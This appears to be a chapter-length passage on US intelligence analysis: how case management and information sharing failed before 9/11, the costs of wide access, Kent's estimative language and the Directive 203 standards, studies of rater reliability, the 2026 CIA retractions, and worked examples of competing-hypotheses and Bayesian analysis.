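Even agents with the right permissions could have trouble using secret material. The inspector general found that a squad of up to 25 people in the New York office shared one secure telephone.

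### Phoenix and Minneapolis

In July 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote to headquarters that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. He recommended listing the schools, contacting them and discussing the theory with the intelligence agencies. Nobody had restricted the memo, but most of its addressees never saw it. The FBI's computer system notified addressees only if the sender had assigned them a task, and searching for documents that named them was so cumbersome that few did it.

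The 9/11 Commission doubted that prompt action on the memo would have uncovered the plot, but thought the memo might have led the FBI to take Zacarias Moussaoui more seriously a month later. Moussaoui, a French citizen with little knowledge of flying, was paying for training on a Boeing 747 simulator in Minnesota. The FBI's Minneapolis office began investigating him on 15 August, and immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his permitted time in the country.

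The case agent suspected a hijacking plot and wanted to search Moussaoui's laptop. FBI headquarters refused to apply for a warrant under the 1978 law because it thought the agent had not linked Moussaoui to a foreign power. Its 4 September summary of the case for other agencies left out the agent's view that Moussaoui planned to hijack a plane. Headquarters also told the Minneapolis office not to give the aviation authorities the agent's fuller report. After the attacks, the FBI learned that Ahmed Ressam, a convicted terrorist who was already cooperating with investigators, recognised Moussaoui from training camps in Afghanistan. That identification would have been enough for the warrant application to go forward.

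On 23 August the CIA's director, George Tenet, received a briefing about Moussaoui titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He saw the case as an FBI matter and did not discuss it with the FBI or the White House. The FBI was handling the case, but its acting director first heard of Moussaoui on 11 September.

### Missing information or a missing manager

The 9/11 Commission's *How to Do It?*, the chapter of its report on reorganising the government, attributes these failures to the lack of anyone managing the whole case. No official could draw on information from every agency, assign the work, follow its progress and take obstacles to someone able to remove them. The chapter treats the common explanation, that the agencies did not share information, as a symptom of this. When the Commission asked who should have managed the case, James Pavitt, the CIA's head of operations, said that everyone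 involved was responsible. The head of the al Qaeda unit recalled thinking that it was not his job to direct what others did.

The simpler explanation fits the June meeting well. A few sentences from Dave could have sent the New York agents looking for Mihdhar while he was still waiting for his new visa. The explanation fits early 2000 less well, because the CIA unit already had the visa information and the flight report, and more copies of the cables would not have made anyone responsible for finding the men. In August 2001 the FBI did receive the information, but it assigned the search to one inexperienced agent with a 30-day deadline. The Commission's diagnosis therefore explains more of the case, though a manager would also have needed access to the NSA and CIA files to do the job.

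Better management might not have prevented the attacks. The Commission's staff doubted watchlisting alone would have stopped them, because al Qaeda had adapted when other operatives failed to enter the country, and neither Mihdhar nor Hazmi was a pilot. The full Commission thought detaining the two men could have derailed the plan, but that finding them in the time left would have taken luck as well as skill.

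In *Spying Blind*, the political scientist Amy Zegart (2007) argued that the agencies worked this way more because of the cultures, incentives and structures they had kept from the Cold War than because of the people who worked in them. She thought the simplest reason the CIA took so long to watchlist Mihdhar was that it had never been in the habit of watchlisting al Qaeda members. One CIA employee told investigators that doing so was "not incumbent" even on the al Qaeda unit.

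Zegart also tracked 340 recommendations for reforming the intelligence agencies, from a dozen unclassified studies published between 1991 and 2001. Before the attacks, the government had fully carried out 35 of them (about 10%) and done nothing about 268 (79%). The count gives minor and major recommendations the same weight, and it can't show how many would have helped. But it shows that the agencies' weaknesses were well known, which makes it harder to blame the failures on a few careless officials in 2000 and 2001.

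An organisational explanation can also excuse managers too easily, and if no one is held accountable for a badly run process, its managers have little reason to improve it. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) found no "single point of failure" and found that many of the failures were systemic, but still recommended that a board examine the managers who had the authority to correct them.

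### Trying to share more

The Commission recommended creating a National Counterterrorism Center, where staff from different agencies would pool intelligence and plan operations, and a national intelligence director with authority over the agencies. Congress created both in 2004, though it gave the director less power than the Commission wanted.

The Commission also objected to the need-to-know rule itself, because the rule assumes that the holder of information can tell in advance who will need it. Officials risked punishment for sharing too much but not for sharing too little. The Commission proposed that writers separate the content of each report from the details of how collectors obtained it. Many people could then read the content, and anyone who needed more could ask for it. The network would record every query.

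The new arrangements faced a test on 25 December 2009, when Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a Nigerian, tried to set off a bomb hidden in his underwear on a flight to Detroit. The bomb failed to explode properly, and passengers and crew overpowered him. A month earlier, his father had warned the US embassy in Nigeria that his son was under the influence of extremists and might be in Yemen. The agencies also had reports that al Qaeda's branch in Yemen was planning an attack, and some of the intelligence pointed to a Nigerian.

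The embassy had passed on the father's warning, and the National Counterterrorism Center had put Abdulmutallab's name in its database. But nobody put him on the list that would have kept him off the plane. The State Department misspelled his name when it ran a check, and so missed that he had a US visa. The White House's review, published in January 2010, found that analysts at the center and the CIA could see the relevant information but had not connected it. It also found that nobody had taken responsibility for fully following up the reports about Yemen.

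Access had clearly improved since 2001, when the New York agents could not get answers about the photographs in front of them. But the government had not solved the problem the Commission considered more basic. Wider sharing may even have made that problem harder, because each analyst had more reports to search and more reason to assume that someone else was following this one.

### What wide access costs

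The following year Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of secret documents. They included about 250,000 State Department cables from around the world, most of which had nothing to do with Manning's work. As part of the effort to share more after 9/11, the State Department had made the cables available on a Defense Department network used by hundreds of thousands of people. It cut off access when the leak became public.

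In 2023 investigators traced Top Secret documents on the war in Ukraine and other subjects to Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard who had posted them in an online chat group. He worked in computer support and had a high clearance because he helped maintain classified systems. The Air Force's inspector general found that his unit had encouraged support staff to attend intelligence briefings so that they would understand the unit's mission, which made it less clear what they needed to know. Some of his superiors had noticed him looking at intelligence unrelated to his job but had not fully reported it.

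The risk of a leak rises quickly when access is this wide. Suppose each person on an access list has one chance in 100,000 of leaking in a given year. For a list of 100 people, the chance of at least one leak is about 0.1%. For 500,000 people it is

1 − 0.99999^500,000 ≈ 0.993,

or more than 99%. Adding 20 reviewers to the list of 100 would raise the chance only from 0.1% to 0.12%. These figures are invented, and real leakers differ widely in what they can reach, but they show why an agency can afford to bring in a few outside reviewers even when it can't afford to open a database to everyone with a clearance. Manning and Teixeira were also no help as checkers of most of what they took. Denying them material unrelated to their jobs would have removed hardly anyone able to spot an error in it.

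The US military has recently restricted access for people who do need the information, according to sources quoted by CNN in July 2026. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reported that the Pentagon and Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, were limiting access to basic information and planning details that the armed services had previously shared widely to coordinate operations. Central Command had also let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews about a mistaken strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Commanders still ordering strikes could have used that information to avoid similar errors.

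One source complained that separating the services stopped them from covering one another's weaknesses. Another US official said that the defence secretary and the head of Central Command were resisting sharing while under White House pressure to show that the war had gone well. Cohen's sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't judge how sensitive the withheld material was. But if the official was right about the motive, the restrictions protected the people whose decisions most needed checking.

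### Who decides

An agency has to decide who will see all the information on a case. Senior officials have the access but lack the time, and the officer who starts a case may move to another job, as happened at the CIA in early 2000. A joint center can bring the information together, but even one with a hundred analysts can leave a case unattended as easily as two agencies can. The Detroit plot suggests that the center also has to assign each serious threat to a named person, who must explicitly hand it over before moving on.

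An organization must also decide who may see across compartments. Someone with access to many of them can find contradictions that no one else can see, but is also the person a foreign intelligence service would most like to recruit. The Holloway report recommended a small standing panel, and the choice of members matters more than their number. For a helicopter raid, a mechanic or a weather forecaster may find faults that another admiral would miss. Units whose job is to challenge others, such as the CIA's Red Cell, can likewise question only the evidence they are allowed to see.

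Finally, people need a way to appeal a refusal. The *Cole* agent's appeal went through the analyst who had turned him down, and she appears to have misunderstood the rules. Intelligence Community Directive 501, issued in 2009, set up a better procedure for the US intelligence agencies. It separates discovering that information exists from receiving it, makes the office that holds the information justify a refusal, and lets disputes go up to the director of national intelligence. Such an appeal has to be fast as well as independent, since Jane sent her request to New York two weeks before the attacks.

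## Writing a judgment that others can check

A reader with access to every file still can't check a judgment whose wording could mean several things. American estimators learned this in March 1951, when their National Intelligence Estimate concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent recalled what happened when somebody asked what that phrase meant.

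A few days after the estimate appeared, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what the phrase meant. Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the text, said he put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant, and their answers were spread from 20% to 80%. They had spent weeks agreeing on the phrase without discovering that they disagreed about how likely an attack was. A follow-up estimate the same year quoted the phrase with added emphasis.

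The board's confusion was typical. The CIA survey *Def of Estimative Expressions* recorded the odds that analysts and policy officials attached to common expressions. For "unlikely", the most frequent answer in both groups was 20%, and about four in five people answered within ten percentage points of it. For "serious possibility", only 49% of analysts and 55% of policy officials answered within ten points of their group's most frequent answer. Agreement on "believe", a word that estimators used constantly, was little better.

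Kent and his colleague Max Foster, a lawyer, tried to fix the problem with a chart. Their first version had eleven grades of probability, more than the evidence could support. The second had five, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take 6) through "probable" (75%, give or take 12) down to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). They reserved "possible" for events that mattered but whose odds they couldn't calculate, and banned adjectives in front of it.

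Some colleagues laughed at the chart, and others objected on principle. Kent called the second group "poets" and himself a "mathematician". The poets thought a writer could convey only a general sense of such matters, and that fixed definitions gave language a false precision. Their best argument was that many readers are poets too, and will miss a distinction however carefully the writer draws it. Kent conceded this and gave up on an agreed vocabulary, though he kept pressing people about it.

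### The standards in Directive 203

The US agencies now have the compulsory vocabulary that Kent wanted. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, which ODNI issues, analysts who express a likelihood in words must use these terms:

| Term | Permitted alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
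| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The bands are wide. "Likely" covers both 56% (odds of about 1.3 to 1) and 79% (nearly 4 to 1), and a minister might reasonably act on one and not the other. "Unlikely" includes a 40% chance of war. Kent was already concerned about this end of the scale, because readers who see "unlikely" tend to stop worrying about an event that may have a nearly one-in-three chance of happening. Still, two people who sign a paper saying "likely" can no longer mean probabilities 60 points apart unless one of them is breaking the rules.

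Fixed meanings also let a reader test a paper's arithmetic. Suppose it says that a leader will likely order an attack, that the army will likely obey such an order, and that an attack would then likely succeed. If "likely" means 70% each time, the chance of a successful attack is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34,

which the directive would call unlikely. A summary that called success likely would be wrong, and a reader could see this without opening a secret file.

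The vocabulary is a small part of the directive. Its five analytic standards require analysis to be objective, independent of political consideration, timely, based on all available sources, and consistent with nine tradecraft standards. These nine tell analysts to:

1. describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods;
2. express and explain the uncertainty in their main judgments;
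3. separate the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgments;
4. analyse alternatives;
5. show why the work matters to its readers and what it implies;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones, or why it hasn't changed;
8. make accurate judgments;
9. use charts, maps and other visual information where they help.

Under these standards, analysts should state any assumption their argument depends on and explain what follows if it is wrong. They should also name indicators, which are events that, if observed, would change the judgment. Under the standard on accuracy, they should not avoid hard judgments for fear of being wrong. Kent had noticed that he and his colleagues did this, writing "apparently" and "reportedly" so that nobody in particular would be responsible for the estimate.

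### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable an event is, while a confidence level, usually high, moderate or low, is how sound the analyst thinks the evidence and reasoning are. Someone about to toss an ordinary coin can put the chance of heads at 50% with high confidence. Someone asked about a fight between two boxers they know nothing about may also say 50%, but with low confidence, because an hour's research could move that to 80%. A decision-maker may therefore gain a lot by waiting for more intelligence about the boxers, but would gain nothing by waiting for more about the coin.

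A confidence level and a likelihood are easy to confuse when they appear in the same sentence. "We have low confidence that an attack is likely" sounds like a prediction that no attack will come, when the writer means that an attack is more likely than not but the evidence is thin. The directive therefore bans putting the two in the same sentence.

The ban followed complaints from senior readers, according to a 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University that ODNI released in 2024. Several estimates, including the October 2002 estimate on Iraq, had used confidence levels without explaining them. The 2007 version of the directive required analysts to state their confidence but didn't define it, and agencies made up their own criteria. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, told the writers of National Intelligence Estimates and the President's Daily Brief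 to separate the two statements. The 2015 directive applied the rule to everyone.

It didn't end the confusion. Agencies were still revising their guidance in late 2018, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default, much as the Army's graders chose B2. The paper traced the confusion to factors, such as the quality of the sources, that affect both likelihood and confidence. It makes no sense to call an invasion almost certain and then report low confidence in that judgment, because weak evidence can't justify near-certainty. One option the paper put forward was to replace confidence levels altogether. If agencies keep them, the explanation after "because" is probably more useful than the label, since a reader can check the explanation.

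### One paragraph, written twice

Here is an invented example of the kind of paragraph the standards are meant to prevent:

> Reporting suggests that Norland may be preparing to move against the port of Vesk. Military activity near the border has increased significantly, and there is a serious possibility of an operation soon. We are confident in this assessment but cannot rule out other explanations.

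Nothing that happened next could show this to be wrong. A version that follows the directive might read:

> Norland is likely to attack the port of Vesk by 30 June. We judged an attack unlikely in March, but changed our view after Norland moved bridging equipment to the border. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because two unconnected sources support it, but neither shows that Norland's leaders have decided to attack. Two brigades with bridging equipment appear 20 kilometres from the river in satellite images taken on 4 and 9 May. A defence ministry official with direct access, whose earlier reports have mostly proved accurate, said on 6 May that staff have until 1 June to finish a plan for crossing the river. We assume that Norland cannot afford to keep two brigades in the field just to pressure Vesk. If it can, an attack is unlikely. A bluff to win lower port fees is unlikely,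 though it would explain everything we have seen. An exercise is very unlikely, because Norland trains in September and has never used bridging equipment in training. We would raise our estimate if field hospitals moved forward, and lower it if the bridging units returned to their depots.

A real paper would add the endnotes that Directive 206 requires, so a colleague with access could pull up the images and look for the bridging equipment. An economist could test the assumption about money without secret information. Anyone can check that the likelihoods of the three explanations could add up to 100%, for example as 65%, 27% and 8%. If the example had called both an attack and a bluff likely, the total would have been at least 110%. The decision-maker can ask about the indicators every morning, and because the judgment has a deadline, everyone will know on 1 July whether the attack came.

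The second version is about four times as long, and someone further up the chain will want to cut it. They will be most tempted to remove the sentence stating the assumption, because the paragraph reads better without it. That sentence is also the most likely to change a minister's mind, because an attack is unlikely if the assumption is false.

### Reviews, surveys and the ombuds

Each agency must review its own finished products against the standards and report to ODNI every year. ODNI also reviews products from all the agencies, focusing on different regions or subjects each year, and reports the findings to Congress. *Objectivity*, an archived ODNI page, says that the office evaluates hundreds of products, interviews senior readers and surveys analysts. Because these reviews cover finished work, the president may already have read a bad paper by the time reviewers find it, though the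 reviews can still improve training.

An analyst who thinks a manager has distorted a judgment for political reasons can complain in confidence to an ombuds. The directive creates this post at ODNI and requires that it go to a senior executive with no other job there. The ombuds can advise analysts, arbitrate and open inquiries. Analysts at other agencies must first use their own agency's procedures, unless they believe those won't keep the complaint confidential.

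It is unclear whether anyone at ODNI still does this job in 2026. The archived page named the ODNI Analytic Ombuds and listed the post's duties, including the survey of analysts. The agencies' current public account mentions only that a 2004 law required ODNI to identify an ombudsman, and it attributes the survey to ODNI as a whole. The directive still requires the post, and changing a web page doesn't abolish it. But the change comes as critics accuse President Trump of dismantling much of what the government built after 9/11, according to *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (Myre, 2026).

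The number of CIA employees worried that political influence was undermining objective analysis rose significantly after Trump returned to office, according to the CIA ombudsman's annual survey. Shane Harris of The Atlantic described the results in July 2026, in an article quoted by Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026). One of the employees' reasons, according to Raw Story's *CIA staffers secretly admit they're scared by Trump's impact on agency* (2026), was Tulsi Gabbard's decision, as director of national intelligence, to revoke the clearances of more than three dozen current and former officials. The CIA hasn't published the results, and Harris couldn't establish how many people answered. Unhappy employees may be more likely to fill in a voluntary survey, but that was presumably also true in earlier years, so this bias casts less doubt on the rise than on the number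 in any one year.

An ombuds is best placed to handle complaints about mid-level managers. ODNI's ombuds reports to a deputy of the director of national intelligence, which is awkward if the complaint is about the director, and confidential advice gives little protection against being fired by the director. *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* (Stabile, 2026) recounts that in May 2025 Director Gabbard fired the two most senior officials of the National Intelligence Council, which produces National Intelligence Estimates. The council had reportedly contradicted the administration's account of the Venezuelan government's links to a criminal gang.

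### Do raters agree?

ODNI's reviewers use a 26-page rating scale to mark papers against the nine tradecraft standards. On most standards, a paper can be rated poor (0), fair (1), good (2) or excellent (3). Two raters discuss the paper and agree on the marks, and a third checks their work. If different raters would give the same paper very different marks, the marks depend more on who rated the paper than on its quality.

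Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019), in *Better Together*, tested this with 15 people who had marked university essays and who held or were studying for research degrees in the humanities. After two hours of training, each spent four days rating the same 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. The reports came from people testing an online reasoning platform, some of them junior intelligence analysts. The raters used eight of the nine standards, omitting the one on changes from earlier judgments because there were no earlier judgments.

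The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports rather than from the raters. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.40 is poor and one above 0.75 is excellent. A single rater's score had a reliability of 0.366. Averaging the scores of two raters raised it to 0.498, three to 0.608, and all 15 to 0.897. The reliability of three raters depended heavily on which three were chosen, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.80.

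Averaging helps because one rater's severity offsets another's generosity. If one rater has reliability *r*, the standard formula for the average of *k* raters is

*k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

With *r* = 0.366 and *k* = 15, this gives 5.49 ÷ 6.124 ≈ 0.90, almost exactly what the study found. But the formula counts anything the raters have in common as agreement, so if all 15 reward neat headings, their average score will also do so very reliably.

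Some raters thought the scale did encourage this. They complained of "box-ticking", in which a report earned marks for separating evidence from assumptions under obvious headings, even if it did so badly. One recalled a report that scored well on clarity without answering the question. Another pointed out that a report could get "fair" for stating a probability with no explanation but a lower mark for explaining it wrongly, which gives analysts a reason to explain less.

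Raters disagreed most on the visual information standard. Dropping it raised the reliability of three raters from 0.608 to 0.759, nearly as large a gain as doubling the number of raters to six. Scores on the accuracy standard were largely unrelated to scores on the others. This is less worrying than it sounds, because raters usually can't know whether a forecast will come true. They instead rate how plainly the author committed to a judgment, as "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned".

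Real reviewers have more experience than these raters, but real papers are harder to judge than self-contained puzzles. The study averaged independent scores, while ODNI's first two raters talk to each other. Their discussion may resolve misunderstandings, or it may let the more forceful rater win. The results are still a good reason not to let one person decide whether a paper meets the standards.

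### What a score leaves out

Tim van Gelder, whose research group carried out the study, has criticised the scale on broader grounds: nobody has an independent measure of a paper's quality to compare the ratings with. Another of the group's studies found that the ratings roughly matched its own members' judgments, but that only compares the scale with the researchers' opinions. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) make a similar complaint about tradecraft in general. They argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that respected insiders shaped its rules and that nobody systematically tested whether those rules work.

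Van Gelder also finds the standards badly divided. One covers sources, data and methods together, so it is unclear how to mark a paper that documents its sources meticulously but doesn't explain its method. Logic and the consideration of alternatives get separate marks, but they overlap, because much intelligence work consists of finding the best explanation for the evidence, and it is hard to do that logically without considering alternatives.

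Adding up the marks makes this worse. Eight of the standards carry up to 3 points each, for a maximum of 24. An otherwise excellent paper with dreadful logic would score 21, the same as one that only lacked a useful map. Multiplying the marks would penalize bad logic properly, but it would also give the paper without a map zero. Van Gelder prefers a rule such as rating a paper excellent only if its logic is excellent and its other marks are at least good. He doesn't know whether ODNI calculates totals.

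Van Gelder's most practical objection is that rating takes too much work. To decide whether a paper has dealt properly with the alternatives, a rater must think of the alternatives, which comes close to redoing the analysis. He suggests that raters could instead start from full marks and deduct points for the faults they find, as an experienced editor would. This would be much faster, but raters would probably miss more omissions, because a missing hypothesis is easier to overlook than a bad argument. Omissions were among the Iraq estimate's worst faults.

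### The nineteen reports

In February 2026 an argument about who should apply the standards became public. The CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered the "retraction or substantive revision" of 19 products from the past decade. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders chosen by the president, had picked them out, and CIA reviewers under Ratcliffe's deputy, Michael Ellis, had agreed with its selection. The board had looked at about 300 products, according to a New York Times report relayed by Hoodline's *D.C. Spy Shake-Up as CIA Yanks 17 ‘Biased’ Reports After Probe* (2026). The CIA withdrew 17 of the 19 and revised the other two.

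The CIA said it withdrew the reports because they fell short of tradecraft standards and were not independent of political consideration. It released redacted versions of three, which dealt with women's role in white extremist movements abroad (2021), pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa (2015), and shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic (2020). A senior CIA official told reporters that the reports covered inappropriate topics and in some cases relied on biased sources, according to The Independent's *Trump's CIA pulls 19 intelligence reports*.

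The Federalist's *CIA Yanks 19 Docs ‘Compromised’ By Leftist Activism* (2026) argued for retraction in more detail. The paper on contraceptives used data from organisations that campaign for access to contraception and abortion. The one on extremism relied on public sources, including The Atlantic, and by its own account had "minimal reporting". Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said he had been sending such papers back for years because they contained no intelligence.

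Former officials told the Times that the papers reflected the priorities of earlier administrations, not poor tradecraft. Brian O'Neill, who once reviewed the President's Daily Brief, read all three and agreed. He wrote in *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* (The Contrarian) that they made clear judgments, cited their evidence and recommended no policy. He expected analysts to respond to the retractions by hedging. Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that such decisions belong to intelligence professionals. He objected in *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) that a politically appointed body seemed to be dictating what analysis was acceptable.

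The directive doesn't forbid sources with an interest in the subject, but it does require analysts to describe possible bias, so it settles less of this dispute than either side suggests. A fair test of the contraception data is therefore whether readers learned who had supplied it and what the suppliers wanted. The admission of "minimal reporting" is the kind of disclosure the directive calls for, and the 2002 estimate on Iraq would have been better with more such admissions. If critics treat them as proof of bad work, analysts will have a reason to leave them out.

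Two of the standards also conflict here. The 2015 paper, as quoted by Stimson (2026) in *CIA retracts, revises 19 past intelligence assessments deemed politically biased*, judged that governments' harsh treatment of LGBT people was "hindering US initiatives in support of LGBT rights". Those initiatives were official policy at the time, and analysts have to explain what their findings mean for their readers' policies. Under a president who opposes the policy, the same sentence looks like support for it. Cotton's complaint is different and more reasonable, since the CIA has a limited number of analysts and others can study contraceptive supplies. But his complaint is about which subjects the agency should study, and choosing a subject badly isn't a breach of tradecraft.

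Stabile defended the extremism paper by pointing to later events. In 2025 an American court sentenced Dallas Humber to 30 years in prison. She had recruited and produced propaganda for a white supremacist network, a role that closely matched what the paper had described. Her case shows that the subject was real, but not that the paper was well sourced, just as finding weapons in Iraq would not have excused the estimate.

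Neither the board nor the profession is an ideal judge. The president appoints the board's members, who include the former Republican congressman Devin Nunes, and is also the most important reader of the work they were judging. Warner's alternative would leave the decision with the writers' colleagues, and the planning of the Iran rescue had shown the risk of letting people review their own work. Outsiders also can't tell how the board chose its 300 products. The rate of 19 in 300, about 6%, would be a useful estimate of how often the CIA breaks the rules if the sample was random, but it means very little if someone went looking for papers on diversity.

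A more convincing review would draw its sample at random from papers on every subject. At least three raters from outside the authors' office and the president's circle would score each paper separately before discussing it, and they would publish their marks for each standard wherever secrecy allowed. The CIA could have published such marks for the three papers it released. It didn't say in its announcement which tradecraft standard any of them had broken, so readers had to work it out for themselves, and they mostly divided along party lines.

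No such review can rate a paper that analysts decided not to write. As Democrats prepared to investigate the administration's handling of the agencies, Representative Jim Himes said there was evidence that analysts were hesitating to write on subjects they thought might be controversial. Himes, a Democrat, has an obvious interest in the matter, and The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say* does not show how widespread the problem was. A confidential survey like the one the CIA's ombudsman runs is one of the few ways to measure it, provided analysts still trust the person asking.

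## Testing methods of reasoning and scoring estimates

A paper can meet every standard in Directive 203 and still reach the wrong conclusion. US agencies try to prevent this by training analysts in structured analytic techniques, which are written procedures for working through a problem. Their designers wanted to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and trust evidence for what one already believes. The techniques help reviewers mainly by leaving a record of the reasoning, so that someone who did not do the analysis can find and question any step they disagree with. When Congress reformed the intelligence agencies in 2004, it required them to use such techniques, then called "alternative analysis".

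The key assumptions check is one of the simplest techniques. The analyst lists what must be true for a conclusion to hold, then asks what supports each assumption, what follows if it is wrong, and whether it was once true but no longer is. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) describes a CIA paper that did this for four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment. An appendix gave the analysts' confidence in each assumption and noted any dissent. In 2002, such a list for Iraq would have started with the assumption that Iraq was hiding weapons.

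### Competing hypotheses, step by step

The best-known technique is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer, a longtime CIA officer, explained it in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles he wrote between 1978 and 1986. In the chapter on ACH, he complained that most analysts choose an answer by intuition and then check whether the evidence fits it. The evidence usually does fit, but it often fits other answers just as well. For example, a doctor can tell from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but it is little help in deciding which illness the patient has.

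The invented case of Norland's troops near the port of Vesk can illustrate the eight steps of ACH. In step 1 the analyst lists the possible explanations, preferably with colleagues who think differently. Here the explanations are an attack, a bluff to win lower port fees, and an exercise. Heuer warned against dropping an explanation just because nothing supports it yet, since an opponent who is good at deception will leave little evidence of it. In step 2 the analyst lists the evidence, including assumptions and anything that should have happened but hasn't. In step 3 the analyst puts both lists into a matrix and works along the row for each piece of evidence, marking whether it fits each explanation (+), counts against it (−) or counts strongly against it (− −).

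| Evidence | Attack | Bluff | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two brigades with bridging equipment are near the river | + | + | − − |
| An official says staff must finish a crossing plan by 1 June | + | + | − |
| Norland has cancelled leave for army engineers | + | + | + |
| Engineers have measured the river's depth | + | + | − |
| Field hospitals have stayed at their depots | − | + | + |
| **Number of minuses** | **1** | **0** | **4** |

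In step 4 the analyst rewords the hypotheses if necessary and removes evidence that doesn't help to choose between them. The cancelled leave fits all three, so the analyst moves it to a separate list. In step 5 the analyst works down the columns and tries to reject hypotheses. Heuer thought the hypothesis with the fewest minuses was probably the most likely, however many pluses the others had, because anyone can compile a long list of pluses for almost any reasonable hypothesis. By this rule the bluff ranks first, the attack second and the exercise last.

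In step 6 the analyst asks which items the result depends on. Only the evidence about field hospitals distinguishes the bluff from the attack, so the two hypotheses are tied if the photographs of the depots are out of date. A reviewer with only ten minutes therefore knows to check the date on a photograph. In steps 7 and 8 the analyst reports how likely every hypothesis is and names future events that would change the ranking, much as Directive 203 now calls for.

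### The same evidence under Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, the method behind the odds for the nerve gas informant, makes use of more of this evidence. The analyst estimates how likely each piece of evidence would be if each hypothesis were true, then multiplies the estimates down the column. Heuer suggested such estimates as an optional refinement of the matrix. Suppose the Norland analysts make them:

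| Evidence | If attack | If bluff | If exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brigades with bridging equipment | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Deadline for the crossing plan | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Cancelled leave | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Measurements of the river | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Hospitals still at their depots | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| **Product** | **0.104** | **0.050** | **0.002** |

If the analysts thought the three hypotheses equally likely beforehand, the probability of an attack is its product divided by the sum of all three:

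0.104 ÷ (0.104 + 0.050 + 0.002) ≈ 0.67.

Bayes' rule gives a 32% probability of a bluff and a 1% probability of an exercise. It makes an attack about twice as likely as a bluff, although Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) ranked the bluff first.

The methods disagree because ACH doesn't count the pluses. A bluff is compatible with almost anything Norland does, so it gets no minuses, but someone who expected an attack would have been more confident of seeing engineers measure the river than someone who expected a bluff. Even the cancelled leave, which the analyst removed in step 4, is 1.6 times as likely before an attack as before a bluff. Without it, the probability of an attack falls from 67% to 56%.

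ACH also leaves out what analysts knew before the evidence arrived. Suppose that, of the ten times Norland has massed troops near a border, six were bluffs, three were exercises and one was an attack. Weighting the products by these frequencies gives a bluff a probability of 73% and an attack 25%. Both methods now rank the bluff first, but the ACH matrix would be the same if Norland had attacked nine times out of ten.

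Bayes' rule also has weaknesses, because the percentages are guesses and multiplying them assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent under any one hypothesis. If Norland arranged both the bridging equipment and the official's story as parts of one deception, the two should count as roughly one piece of evidence. Heuer called the number of minuses a rough ranking and told analysts, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision."

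The ranking can also depend on where an analyst draws the line between one minus and two. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and that three items count more heavily against B. All of them give A five minuses. One gives B two minuses for each item, for a total of six, and ranks A first. Another gives B two minuses for two of the items and one for the third, for a total of five, and reports a tie. The third analyst uses single minuses throughout, gives B three and ranks it first. A reviewer comparing the matrices would mistake this difference in notation for a disagreement about the evidence.

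### Trying the techniques on people

Agencies taught these techniques for years without finding out whether they worked. Heuer noted in 2009 that no part of the US intelligence community had the authority or resources to test them systematically. In 2014 Artner and his colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, interviewed managers, analysts and specialists in analytic methods and found that none of their agencies routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of analysis.

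The RAND researchers also read 63 recent papers from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Intelligence Council. They found structured techniques in 18 and thought that these papers generally considered a wider range of outcomes than the rest. That is weak evidence, because many of the 18 used alternative scenarios, which involve several outcomes almost by definition.

Earlier experiments had given mixed results. According to Artner and colleagues, structured hypothesis testing made military analysts markedly more accurate in one of two tests, published in 2000, but had little effect in the other. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner and Adelman, 2004) tested ACH on just 24 participants. The method reduced confirmation bias only among those without an intelligence background, partly because the professionals had shown less bias to begin with.

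Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) ran a larger test at a British intelligence organisation, described in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*. They randomly divided 50 analysts into two equal groups. One group had half a day's training in ACH and was told to use it. The other group worked however they liked and had the training afterwards.

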